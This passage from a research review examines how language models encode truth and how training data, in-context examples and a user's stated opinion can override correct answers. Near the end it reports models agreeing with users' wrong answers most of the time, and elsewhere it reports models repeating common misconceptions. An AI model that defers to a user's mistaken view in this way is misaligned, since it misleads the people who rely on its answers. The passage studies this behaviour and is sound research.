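This shows the effect doesn't depend on four-token examples or a single layer. But the researchers built the clustering into the data and trained each network on only one kind of fact, so the test doesn't show whether a direction learned from languages would also work for birthplaces. Working the same way across subjects is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief-like state.

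Meta's Llama-3-8B was trained on a large general corpus, so it is a better test of whether ordinary text has the same effect. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about what language someone speaks, after other sentences of the same kind. The right answer was 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. A linear classifier also separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and last layers.

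They then steered the model by subtracting the average hidden state for false sentences from the average for true ones, multiplying the difference by 3 and adding it to the hidden states at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences. That fits the theory, in which a signal of falsehood lowers the model's confidence in what it has stored.

The steering result has another possible explanation, though. The added vector came from sentences that named the right or wrong language, so it might promote right answers directly, without changing how the model treats the context. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also gives a reason for caution, since its experiments suggest that models can encode general truth directions that don't affect whether their output is truthful.

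To see how the signal develops in a large model, Ravfogel and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true, and how much more uncertain the model's prediction was after false statements.

| Training step | Facts completed | Probe AUROC | Extra entropy after false statements |
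|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The two phases are much less distinct here. The truth signal grows while the model is still learning facts, perhaps because a real corpus keeps supplying new ones. But the extra uncertainty after false statements keeps growing late in training, when the model is learning few new facts.

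The mechanism also seems to differ in Pythia, where Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal. The signal builds up gradually over many layers instead. They present cancellation and rescaling as one way a network can come to encode truth, and probably not the only one. For large models, the evidence therefore supports the general pattern more than this mechanism.

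### What the network does with the signal

The toy world is a counterexample to the reasoning behind the strong version of the claim. The network trained only on next-token prediction, with no labels or stylistic hints. It still learned to represent whether a statement was true, because this helped it predict the next statement.

But the network uses this representation to continue falsehood with falsehood. After about 1,000 batches, it had no linear truth encoding and gave the correct attribute even after a false statement. Later in training, it had the encoding and its loss had improved, but it gave the correct attribute a lower probability after a false statement. A drop in accuracy after a false statement can therefore come from a network that has learned to recognise the falsehood, as the example with two kinds of author suggested. Neither style nor copying can explain the drop in this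 network.

Even in false examples, the one-layer network's predictions show small peaks at the correct attributes, so the network still has the facts stored. Context seems to be overriding correctness more than changing what counts as true. However, the two statements in an example are always both true or both random, so a probe's result could reflect either "this statement is false" or "this text is unreliable". Distinguishing these requires examples with a true statement in unreliable text or a false statement in reliable text.

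### "True" means frequent

Ravfogel and colleagues state explicitly that the correct attribute in the toy world is just the one that appears most often with its subject. If the generator usually paired France with Rome, the network would store Rome, and the same cancellation would mark "France, Paris" as the false pair. The network learns agreement with the majority of its training text, which matches factual correctness only where the majority is right.

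Common misconceptions are the obvious problem, because they sound true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models track what is true or what sounds true, using saved versions of the open model OLMo 3. The prompts contained obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", with their correct labels. The models then had to judge surprising truths and popular misconceptions. The labels fit both "is true" and "sounds true", but a model that goes by what sounds true will reject the true claim "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury".

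Performance rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving steadily, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data affects which one prevails. More next-token training did not reliably shift the models from answers that sound true to answers that are true. This is roughly what we would expect if prediction rewards agreement with common text, although the swings suggest that the models could sometimes do better than match common text.

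### Truth as a trait of authors

Joshi and colleagues had earlier proposed a related explanation based on who wrote the text. No author is right about everything, so a model that only learned what each author believes would have no general representation of truth. Joshi and colleagues suggest that reliable authors resemble each other, for example in their formal style and the facts they agree on. A model can group such authors into a persona and use it to predict what one of them will write about a new topic. In terms of the mixture formula, a persona is a group of similar latent sources.

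Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, with questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. A probe given only the question could predict better than guessing whether the coming answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65%. They concluded that the model infers a truthful or untruthful persona from the question. But the probe may partly have detected which questions were hard for Alpaca. It beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so topic alone can't explain the result, but differences in difficulty within a topic still might.

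They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the model's general tendency to answer truthfully, since the facts in the training answers did not help with the test questions. But the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because "No" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model can score higher by saying it more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

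Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to AI assistants in general. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They also point out that if a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. A model's false statement can have either cause, and only an "intended" mistake supports the weak version of the claim.

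A persona could also form from style alone, without any check against stored facts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" form within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining. They didn't test truthfulness. In Pythia, the truth probe was still no better than guessing after 0.7% of the training steps. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a model has to learn facts before it can form a truth signal.

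To isolate the role of the author, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic equations with invented operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. Each equation began with a token naming its author. In one version of the data, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In another, each author was reliable on some operators and unreliable on others.

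When the data contained consistently reliable authors, a probe could predict more accurately whether the network's answer would be true, even for operators the probe had not been trained on. The network also extended an author's habits to an operator that author had never used in training. Without a group of consistently reliable authors, the network mostly predicted false answers when the most reliable author used the new operator, because the most similar author in the training data got that operator wrong.

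Each training example in this experiment was a single equation, so the author's name was the only clue to reliability. In Ravfogel and colleagues' setup there are no names, and the only clue is whether the previous statement matches what the model has memorized. The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions about what a model does after a falsehood written in the style of an encyclopedia. If it judges reliability by style, it should continue with true statements. If it judges by memory, it should become less confident in true statements. A real model could rely partly on each.

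Joshi and colleagues also trained probes to read the true answer and the false answer from the arithmetic network's hidden state at the equals sign, before it gave an answer. The probes recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, for reliable and unreliable authors alike. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the author, so the right answer is present in the hidden state even when the network writes the wrong one. In this experiment both answers were equally easy to compute, which may not be true of real text.

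## Training on falsehoods that follow a rule

Errors that follow a rule can be as easy to predict as right answers. If a student always expands a(b + c) as ab + c, a model can learn that rule from the student's work just as it would learn the correct one. A random error follows no rule, so a model can't predict it on a problem it hasn't seen. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether this difference affects how much probability a model gives to right answers when its training text contains right and wrong solutions equally often.

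Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. The correct answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, for example, and a slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. In another corpus, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one false rule. A rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets would turn 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, making the answer 2x + 5.

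Unlike the networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, Krestnikov's models had no clue to whether a right or a wrong solution would follow.

### Scoring an answer against every possible error

Researchers usually compare the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. This exaggerates the model's preference for the right answer when errors can take several forms. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, and a certain problem has ten wrong answers that it treats as equally likely. If its predictions match the training frequencies, it gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer then wins every comparison with a single wrong answer, with 50 / (50 + 5) = 91% of their combined probability, even though the model gives wrong answers a total probability of 50%.

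Krestnikov's measure instead includes every error that the program generating the problems could have made:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

In the example, the share is 50 / (50 + 10 × 5) = 50%. A model that had memorised which wrong solution goes with the problem would assign 50% to that solution and 0% to the other nine, so its share would also be 50%. Copying the training frequencies therefore always gives a share of 50%, however many errors are possible.

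A share above 50% means the model gives right answers more probability than their frequency justifies. The loss doesn't reward this, so any such preference must come from how networks learn and generalise.

A share below 50% is harder to interpret, because a model that is bad at mathematics also gives some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. Krestnikov estimated this effect by training models on arithmetic problems with only correct solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% for a model with 86 million parameters, but 64.1% for one with 3.5 million.

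### Random errors and a consistent rule

The table gives averages over four training runs. The pairwise column is the percentage of problems on which the model gave the right solution a higher average probability per token than the wrong one from the corpus.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pairwise wins, random errors | Share, consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
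| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the models favoured right answers over random errors, but the share was only nine points above chance. The pairwise figure was 37 points above chance, about four times as much. In the smaller models, the pairwise comparison suggests a strong preference, but the share shows none. A second corpus, in which right and wrong solutions did not come in matched pairs, gave a similar share of 59.4% at 86 million parameters, and the preference was already visible at 12 million.

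At no size did the models favour right answers over wrong answers that followed a consistent false rule. Splitting can't affect this result, because the rule allows only one wrong answer per problem. The shares are slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share at 86 million parameters was 49.3%.

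When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the correct one, the smallest models usually favored it. They gave the false solution more probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors had less influence, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, copying the frequencies would give correct solutions a share of 20%, but their share was 36.1% in the 86-million-parameter models.

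The structure of the errors also affected how often the models wrote right answers. Krestnikov gave them 500 new problems and always took the most likely next token. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8%, and those trained with errors that followed a consistent rule solved 35.5%. At 12 million the figures were 46.7% and 31.7%, although the share showed no preference for right answers at that size. As in the example of the careless authors, a model may often write the right answer just because the errors in its training text are scattered.

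### Larger models and errors they can predict

The 59.0% result comes from problems that were in the training data. On new problems, models of the same GPT-2-like design with up to 202 million parameters stayed below 50%, and one with 413 million reached only 51.2%. A newer design, Qwen3, had a clear preference at 418 million parameters and kept it at sizes up to 3.08 billion. The network's design may therefore matter as well as its size.

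For these larger models, Krestnikov added a test in which the errors look random but follow a rule. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem is the right answer plus one of ten fixed numbers, chosen by the last digit of one number in the problem. A model that learns this rule can predict the error. The table shows the right answer's share on new problems. A model that only copied the frequencies would give it a share between 50% and 51.3%.

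| Parameters | Random errors | One consistent rule | Learnable choice of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

When the choice depended on two or three digits, a harder rule to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. Krestnikov also tried a rule that used all the numbers in the problem. No model learned it, and the share was 53% to 56%, about the same as with random errors. The advantage of right answers thus depended on whether the model could predict the errors.

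A share of about 43% does not show that the models favoured the false answers. At 474 million parameters, the right answer had 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the pattern selects. Its share among all the answers fell below 50% because the model also gave probability to the other possible errors, as it would if it had learned the pattern only partly. Training on these errors may also have made the model less confident in right answers. Krestnikov kept only the ratios between probabilities and deleted the trained models, so could not tell these explanations apart. The random and learnable corpora also contained different problems, so the models may have differed in how well they learned to multiply.

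### Why compression is not an established explanation

The paper's title refers to the idea that started the project, which is that training favours whatever compresses best. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, since a token with predicted probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to store. Correct solutions compress well because a few rules produce all of them. Errors that follow a consistent false rule compress about as well, but random errors have to be stored one by one. If the idea is right, a model should rate correct answers as more likely than random errors and about as likely as errors that follow a consistent rule.

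The idea also predicts that models should prefer right answers more strongly as the false system becomes more complex. Krestnikov claimed this in the first version of the paper but has since withdrawn the claim. The main evidence came from models trained with several false rules for each type of problem, with the generator picking one at random each time. Going from one rule to two raised the right answer's pairwise wins from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The wins increased only because the wrong answers now split their probability.

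Another experiment used a single false rule that adds a number from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. A longer table makes the rule more complex, but the rule still gives only one wrong answer per problem. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew, when measured against that wrong answer alone. The share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four table sizes when measured against every answer the table could have produced. A model that hasn't memorised the table spreads its probability over the entries, so it appears to prefer the right answer when the comparison includes only one wrong answer.

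Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that consistent errors do better than right answers and that the preference exists at every model size. Compression could still explain why right answers do better than random errors, but none of the experiments show that it does.

The one-entry table is an exception to the main finding. It adds the same number every time, which makes it a consistent rule with one wrong answer per problem, so the models should have treated it like the other consistent rules. Yet right answers had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The reason may be that this rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has not tested this. The claim that next-token training never favours the truth over a consistent falsehood would therefore be too strong.

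A false rule may also do worse if it has to agree with other parts of the text. In one variant, Krestnikov added checks that linked different kinds of problem. At 86 million parameters, the right answer then won 60.5% of pairwise comparisons, up from 51.4%. The result is only suggestive because Krestnikov did not calculate the share for this variant, but it matters for real text, where a false belief often conflicts with other things people write.

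### Changing the names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov tested whether the result extends beyond mathematics by training models on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, with names and other specific terms replaced in half the paragraphs. One version replaced each term with a random one of the same kind. Another used a fixed mapping, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo".

With the fixed mapping, the models gave the original paragraph more probability than the altered one in 45.9% to 48.7% of cases, so they did not favour the original. With random replacements the figure was about 70%, but this doesn't show a preference, because a typical paragraph had eight terms to replace. That allows so many altered versions that a model copying the frequencies in its training text would give the original more probability almost every time.

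The fixed mapping can also produce true sentences, as when it turns "Paris is the capital of France" into "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". Even when the result is false, the mapping preserves the relations between names, much like a translation into another vocabulary. The test supports the finding that models learn consistent text whatever it refers to, but it provides less evidence about false beliefs that contradict the rest of what people write.

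Krestnikov measured only the models' outputs. A model that divides its probability evenly between a right answer and a false rule's answer must be able to compute both, like the arithmetic network whose hidden states Joshi and colleagues probed. It could also represent which answer is correct without using that information in its output, although representing it would do little to improve its predictions on a corpus with equal amounts of both.

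*What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a probing experiment on the hidden states of an existing model that was trained further on false facts. After this training, true and false statements were harder to separate with a linear classifier. False training text can therefore affect a model's truth direction as well as its answers, but this experiment doesn't show what happens in a model trained on contradictions from the start.

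### Common misconceptions

The closest everyday equivalent of a consistent false rule is a common misconception, because many people give the same wrong answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The paper distinguished two reasons why a model might give a false answer. One is that it has not learned the task well enough, as when GPT-3 got 1241 × 123 wrong, and a better predictor should make fewer such mistakes. The other is that the false answer is common in the training text, in which case a better predictor should give it more often. The paper called this second kind of false answer an imitative falsehood.

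Their results fit this account. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, but smaller versions did not.

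Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well by saying little. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where that was impossible. The researchers had lowered GPT-3's score by removing questions it consistently got right, but larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, which had not been used for filtering. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The misconceptions, rather than the questions' form, seem to have caused most of the trend.

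That trend has since disappeared. In 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version with one true and one false answer per question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which describes this version, estimated that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was close to human performance. It also reported that recent base models seem to improve with size even without post-training. Models with post-training still did much better than base models of similar general ability.

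The improvement in base models conflicts with the simple prediction that better next-token predictors repeat more misconceptions. A larger model may be better at distinguishing text that repeats a myth from text that corrects it, a distinction that Krestnikov's corpora did not allow. Newer training data may also contain more corrections or the benchmark itself.

TruthfulQA scores are hard to interpret, however, because the style of an answer partly reveals whether it is true. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The new version reduced this problem but did not remove it. In *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), a classifier trained on six features of the answers, such as length and number of negations, picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy.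 Most of the signal came from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 of the true answers and only 49 of the false ones, which is natural for questions about myths.

This also affects truth probes. Namjoo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on several models' hidden states for TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. When trained on a subset of TruthfulQA whose true and false answers differed less in style, it chose the true answer 45.0% of the time, still worse than guessing. The original probe had evidently learned a good deal about style.

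Models can also do well on famous myths and badly on less familiar ones. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people and models on myths about autism. GPT-4 had an error rate of 41.6%, Claude 44.1% and Gemini 48.7%, all higher than the human average. The models did better on widely debunked myths, such as the idea that screen use causes autism. This is what one would expect if a model's answer depends on both how often its training text repeats a myth and how often that text corrects it. These models are older than the best systems of late 2026, so the error rates may be out of date.

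## How a false pattern in the prompt overrides the right answer

A prompt can also contain a false rule when the model has already learned the right one in training. Researchers can then track the model's provisional answers from layer to layer and see where the wrong answer replaces the right one. The weak version of the claim, that context overrides correctness, is most convincing if the right answer ranks highest in earlier layers but not in later ones.

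### Examples with wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues tested whether a false pattern in the prompt overrides the right answer in text classification. Their prompts contained up to 40 labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new text for the model to label. In the misleading prompts, every text of a given class had the same wrong label.

After 40 examples with wrong labels, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate than after 40 with correct labels. On datasets with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the specific wrong label that matched the rule in the examples, so it was following the pattern and not just guessing.

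Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read a provisional answer at each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy tended to rise with right examples and fall with wrong ones. The researchers call this drop overthinking, because the model would have been more accurate if it had stopped at an earlier layer. They found it in all 11 models they tested, including three instruction-tuned ones.

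To measure how much the late layers matter, the researchers switched them off and had the model answer from the hidden state just before those layers. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, no late layers | Right examples, full model | Right examples, no late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
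| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Without its late layers, GPT-J gained 10 points of accuracy after wrong examples and lost less than two after right ones. The other two models gained little, given a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even in GPT-J, more than half of the gap remained, with accuracy still 16 points lower after wrong examples than after right ones. After wrong examples, the early layers therefore give more accurate answers than the full model, but the wrong examples still lower their accuracy.

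Most of the harm from GPT-J's late layers came from attention heads, which bring in information from the examples. Switching off only the late heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while doing the same to only the late MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, left it at 38.0%.

Halawi and colleagues suspected that models repeat false labels from the prompt because of a variant of the induction head, a type of attention head. When a name reappears in a prompt, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and copies the token that followed it. The variant would look for earlier items of the same class instead of the same token. In a toy dataset where vegetables were labeled "sport", when the model reached "beet", one head attended to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

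They picked the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly on the toy data and switched them off. On the 14 real datasets, this shrank the gap in accuracy between prompts with right examples and prompts with wrong ones by 38.9% on average, and accuracy after right examples dropped only a little. Switching off five random heads barely reduced the gap. On the toy data, the five heads also raised the wrong label's raw score by 6.5 more than the right label's, while random sets of heads had no such effect.

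Two other results make the early right answers harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in the film reviews, the early layers did no better than chance. So the early answers seem to rely on a link between the text and the meaning of the label word, which a model can learn from ordinary text. Stopping early also improved accuracy on most datasets when all the examples were right, so late layers can lower accuracy even without a false pattern.

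### Sums that are off by one

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a pattern that models can't follow by copying, because the answer it calls for never appears earlier in the prompt. Their prompts list sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 and end with 3+3=. The ordinary answer is 6, but the pattern calls for 7. All six models they tested picked up the pattern to some extent, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 followed it almost perfectly after eight examples.

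To find the components responsible, Ye and colleagues ran Gemma-2 9B on an off-by-one prompt and on a matching prompt with ordinary sums. They then moved the output of one head from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run. If the answer shifted from 7 back towards 6, that head had helped to add the one. By repeating this along different connections, they found three groups of heads:

1. Eight heads register the mismatch in each example. When the model reads "1+1=", it prepares the answer 2, but the next token is 3. At the 3, these heads attend back to the "=", where the model had prepared the 2.
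2. Six heads carry the "+1" forward. At the last "=" in the prompt, they attend to the answers in the earlier examples and pick up what the first eight heads stored there.
3. Four heads in the last two layers finalise the output.

This account of what each group does is a hypothesis, which Ye and colleagues tested most thoroughly for the six heads that carry the "+1". With 16 examples, Gemma gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When they replaced the outputs of the six heads with those from the ordinary run, Gemma gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Replacing six random heads changed little. Setting the original six heads to zero also restored the ordinary sum, which suggests that the replacement outputs weren't just supplying the answer.

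These heads encode an operation rather than a specific answer. Ye and colleagues added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones to a prompt that only asks the model to repeat a digit. One head made the next higher digit more likely, another made all larger digits more likely, and a third made the original digit less likely. Together they raised the answer by one. When the examples were off by two or by minus one, the outputs changed to match.

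The logit lens readings fit this account. The off-by-one and ordinary prompts gave similar readings until about layer 25 of 42, and the ordinary answer's advantage dropped sharply only after layer 38. Ye and colleagues found the same three groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and, less clearly, Mistral 7B. The heads they identified in Gemma account for 78% of the shift from ordinary to off-by-one answers, so other components must contribute.

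### When following the pattern is the task

The off-by-one result counts against the strong version of the claim. Gemma computes 6 and then changes it to 7, and it answers 6 again once six of its 672 heads stop contributing. If it represented only what fits the prompt, one might expect it to go straight from the examples to 7. The result is close to what the weak version describes, since the right answer is available inside the model even though it writes a different one.

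However, the experiment doesn't show that Gemma represents 6 as correct. A model that adds one to a sum has to compute the sum first, so 6 would appear before 7 even in a model with no notion of correctness. The swapped labels raise the same problem, because a model has to identify a text's class before it can apply the rule that swaps its label. In both cases the right answer helps to predict the wrong one, so next-token training can reward computing the right one. The logit lens can't distinguish between representing 6 as correct and representing it as likely, because it shows provisional predictions, and in ordinary text 6 is both the true answer to 3+3 and the likely one.

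It is also debatable whether 7 is wrong. Someone who found these sums in a puzzle book would be expected to answer 7 rather than 6. Task correctness depends on a standard outside the text, but the examples are the prompt's only evidence of which standard applies. On this reading, the context defines the question, and the model answers it correctly. The argument is weaker for film reviews, since "positive" already has a meaning, but a person shown 40 reviews with swapped labels might also conclude that the labels were meant that way.

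Ye and colleagues' other tasks support this reading. The same six heads help Gemma with a cipher that shifts each letter by two places, and with addition in base 8, where 25+16=43 is correct. For base 8, the model seems to compute the ordinary sum, 41, and then adjust it. In two kinds of sum that needed an adjustment, it made none in 68% and 83% of cases, and without the six heads it never made one. The heads that spoil right answers in some prompts can therefore also correct wrong ones, so removing them to make a model more truthful would also take away a useful ability.

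A better test of override would include a statement that the rule doesn't apply. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this, with 3,500 questions on subjects from physics to history. Each prompt contains a pseudoscientific rule, worked examples that follow it, and a hint that the rule is, for instance, somebody's personal theory. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct answer to 49.6% of the questions and the rule's answer to 40.4%. The other five frontier models gave the rule's answer more often than the correct one, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the rule's answer to 81.9% of the questions.

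The examples misled models more than the stated rule did. Among responses from Qwen3 base models that gave either the real answer or the false rule's answer, the share of real answers rose by 29.8 percentage points on average when the examples were removed, and by 7.5 when only the statement of the rule was removed. The hints reduce the ambiguity, but the prompts include no statement that the rule is false and no instruction to ignore it, so a model could still take the question to be about the theory.

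### Stored facts against the prompt

A prompt can also contradict a stored fact in a single sentence, with no pattern to learn. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the fact in question. Larger models tended to give the stored answer more often, but the wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" changed the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points.

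In some apparent overrides, the model couldn't have given the right answer anyway. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't identify who wrote a book even without a false statement in the prompt. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could correctly name at least 85% of the capitals, so false statements about capitals did conflict with answers those models could otherwise give.

Jin and colleagues (2024) explained conflicts between a model's stored answer and the one in the prompt by distinguishing memory heads, which are attention heads that promote the stored answer, from context heads, which promote the prompt's answer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that a head's role can change with the prompt. The paper identified four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal made a false capital more likely when the prompt stated it in one sentence.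 When a coherent passage supported the false capital, removing two of those heads made it less likely.

The effects of removing heads also don't simply add up. After such a passage, the right capital had a probability of 3%. Switching off the three heads whose removal helped most raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 14%. A head's behavior depends on the input it gets from earlier layers, so a head that copies false labels in one experiment may do something else elsewhere.

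*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes related "entrainment heads", which make tokens that have appeared in the prompt more likely even if nothing there contradicts the model's stored knowledge. In models that take images as well as text, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that a small set of upper-layer heads settles conflicts between the image and stored knowledge. Attention tended to favour the image, while MLPs tended to favour stored knowledge.

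Gao and Gao (2026) give the most detailed account of how a model follows labelled examples in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters process short labelled sentences. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers mark each label with the class of the sentence before it. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which they call readers, then find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. The readers do much the same job as Halawi and colleagues' five heads, and they also do it with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". They are therefore general tools for using examples, and they produce errors when the examples are wrong.

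Gao and Gao also separated the influence of the examples from that of the label words' meaning. They gave models the same prompts with ordinary labels, such as "animal" and "food", and with those labels swapped. For each prompt they computed a margin, the log-probability of the label the examples call for minus that of the other label. With ordinary labels the two influences point the same way, and with swapped labels they oppose each other:

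ordinary margin = R + P

swapped margin = R − P

R is half the sum of the two margins and measures the influence of the examples. P is half their difference and measures the influence of word meaning. The table shows the results for four sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Ordinary margin | Swapped margin | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
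| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model the two influences cancel out. Both grow with size, but the influence of the examples grows faster, so the largest model follows swapped labels most often. The two influences are similar in strength. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found them nearly equal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% after eight with swapped labels.

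Gao and Gao found that word meaning starts to influence these models in their late layers, where it competes with the readers. So a model can follow swapped labels without first settling on the ordinary label.

Model size seems to have opposite effects in the two kinds of conflict. Larger models are more likely to give the correct capital of Poland despite the prompt, but less likely to keep to the usual meaning of "animal". They also did slightly worse on the pseudoscience questions, where the Qwen3 base models' rate of real answers fell from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion. One possible reason is that a series of consistent examples looks like a convention, while a single false sentence looks like a mistake. A model that infers the source of a text should treat the two differently, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

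### Does the right answer still come first?

In newer models, right and wrong answers also tend to separate in late layers, but there is less evidence that the right answer leads in earlier ones. The clearest apparent case is in *In-Context Fixation*, where Liu (2026) gave models eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families answered "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% after examples with balanced labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens favoured "dog" in nearly 100% of cases at layers 9 to 11, and in none by layer 14.

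Later layers may be overriding a right answer here, but the lens may instead be biased towards "dog". Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a lens that favoured that answer at those layers, whatever the text, would also score 100%. With balanced labels, accuracy fell from about 100% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. Liu points out that any such bias would affect both kinds of prompt. That makes the comparison between them fair, but it doesn't show that the model had worked out the right answer by layer 9.

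A user's wrong opinion can prevent the right answer from taking the lead inside a model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion, and the user's wrong answer pulled ahead if they had. The opinion seems to have stopped a preference for the right answer from forming, rather than overriding one as the title suggests.

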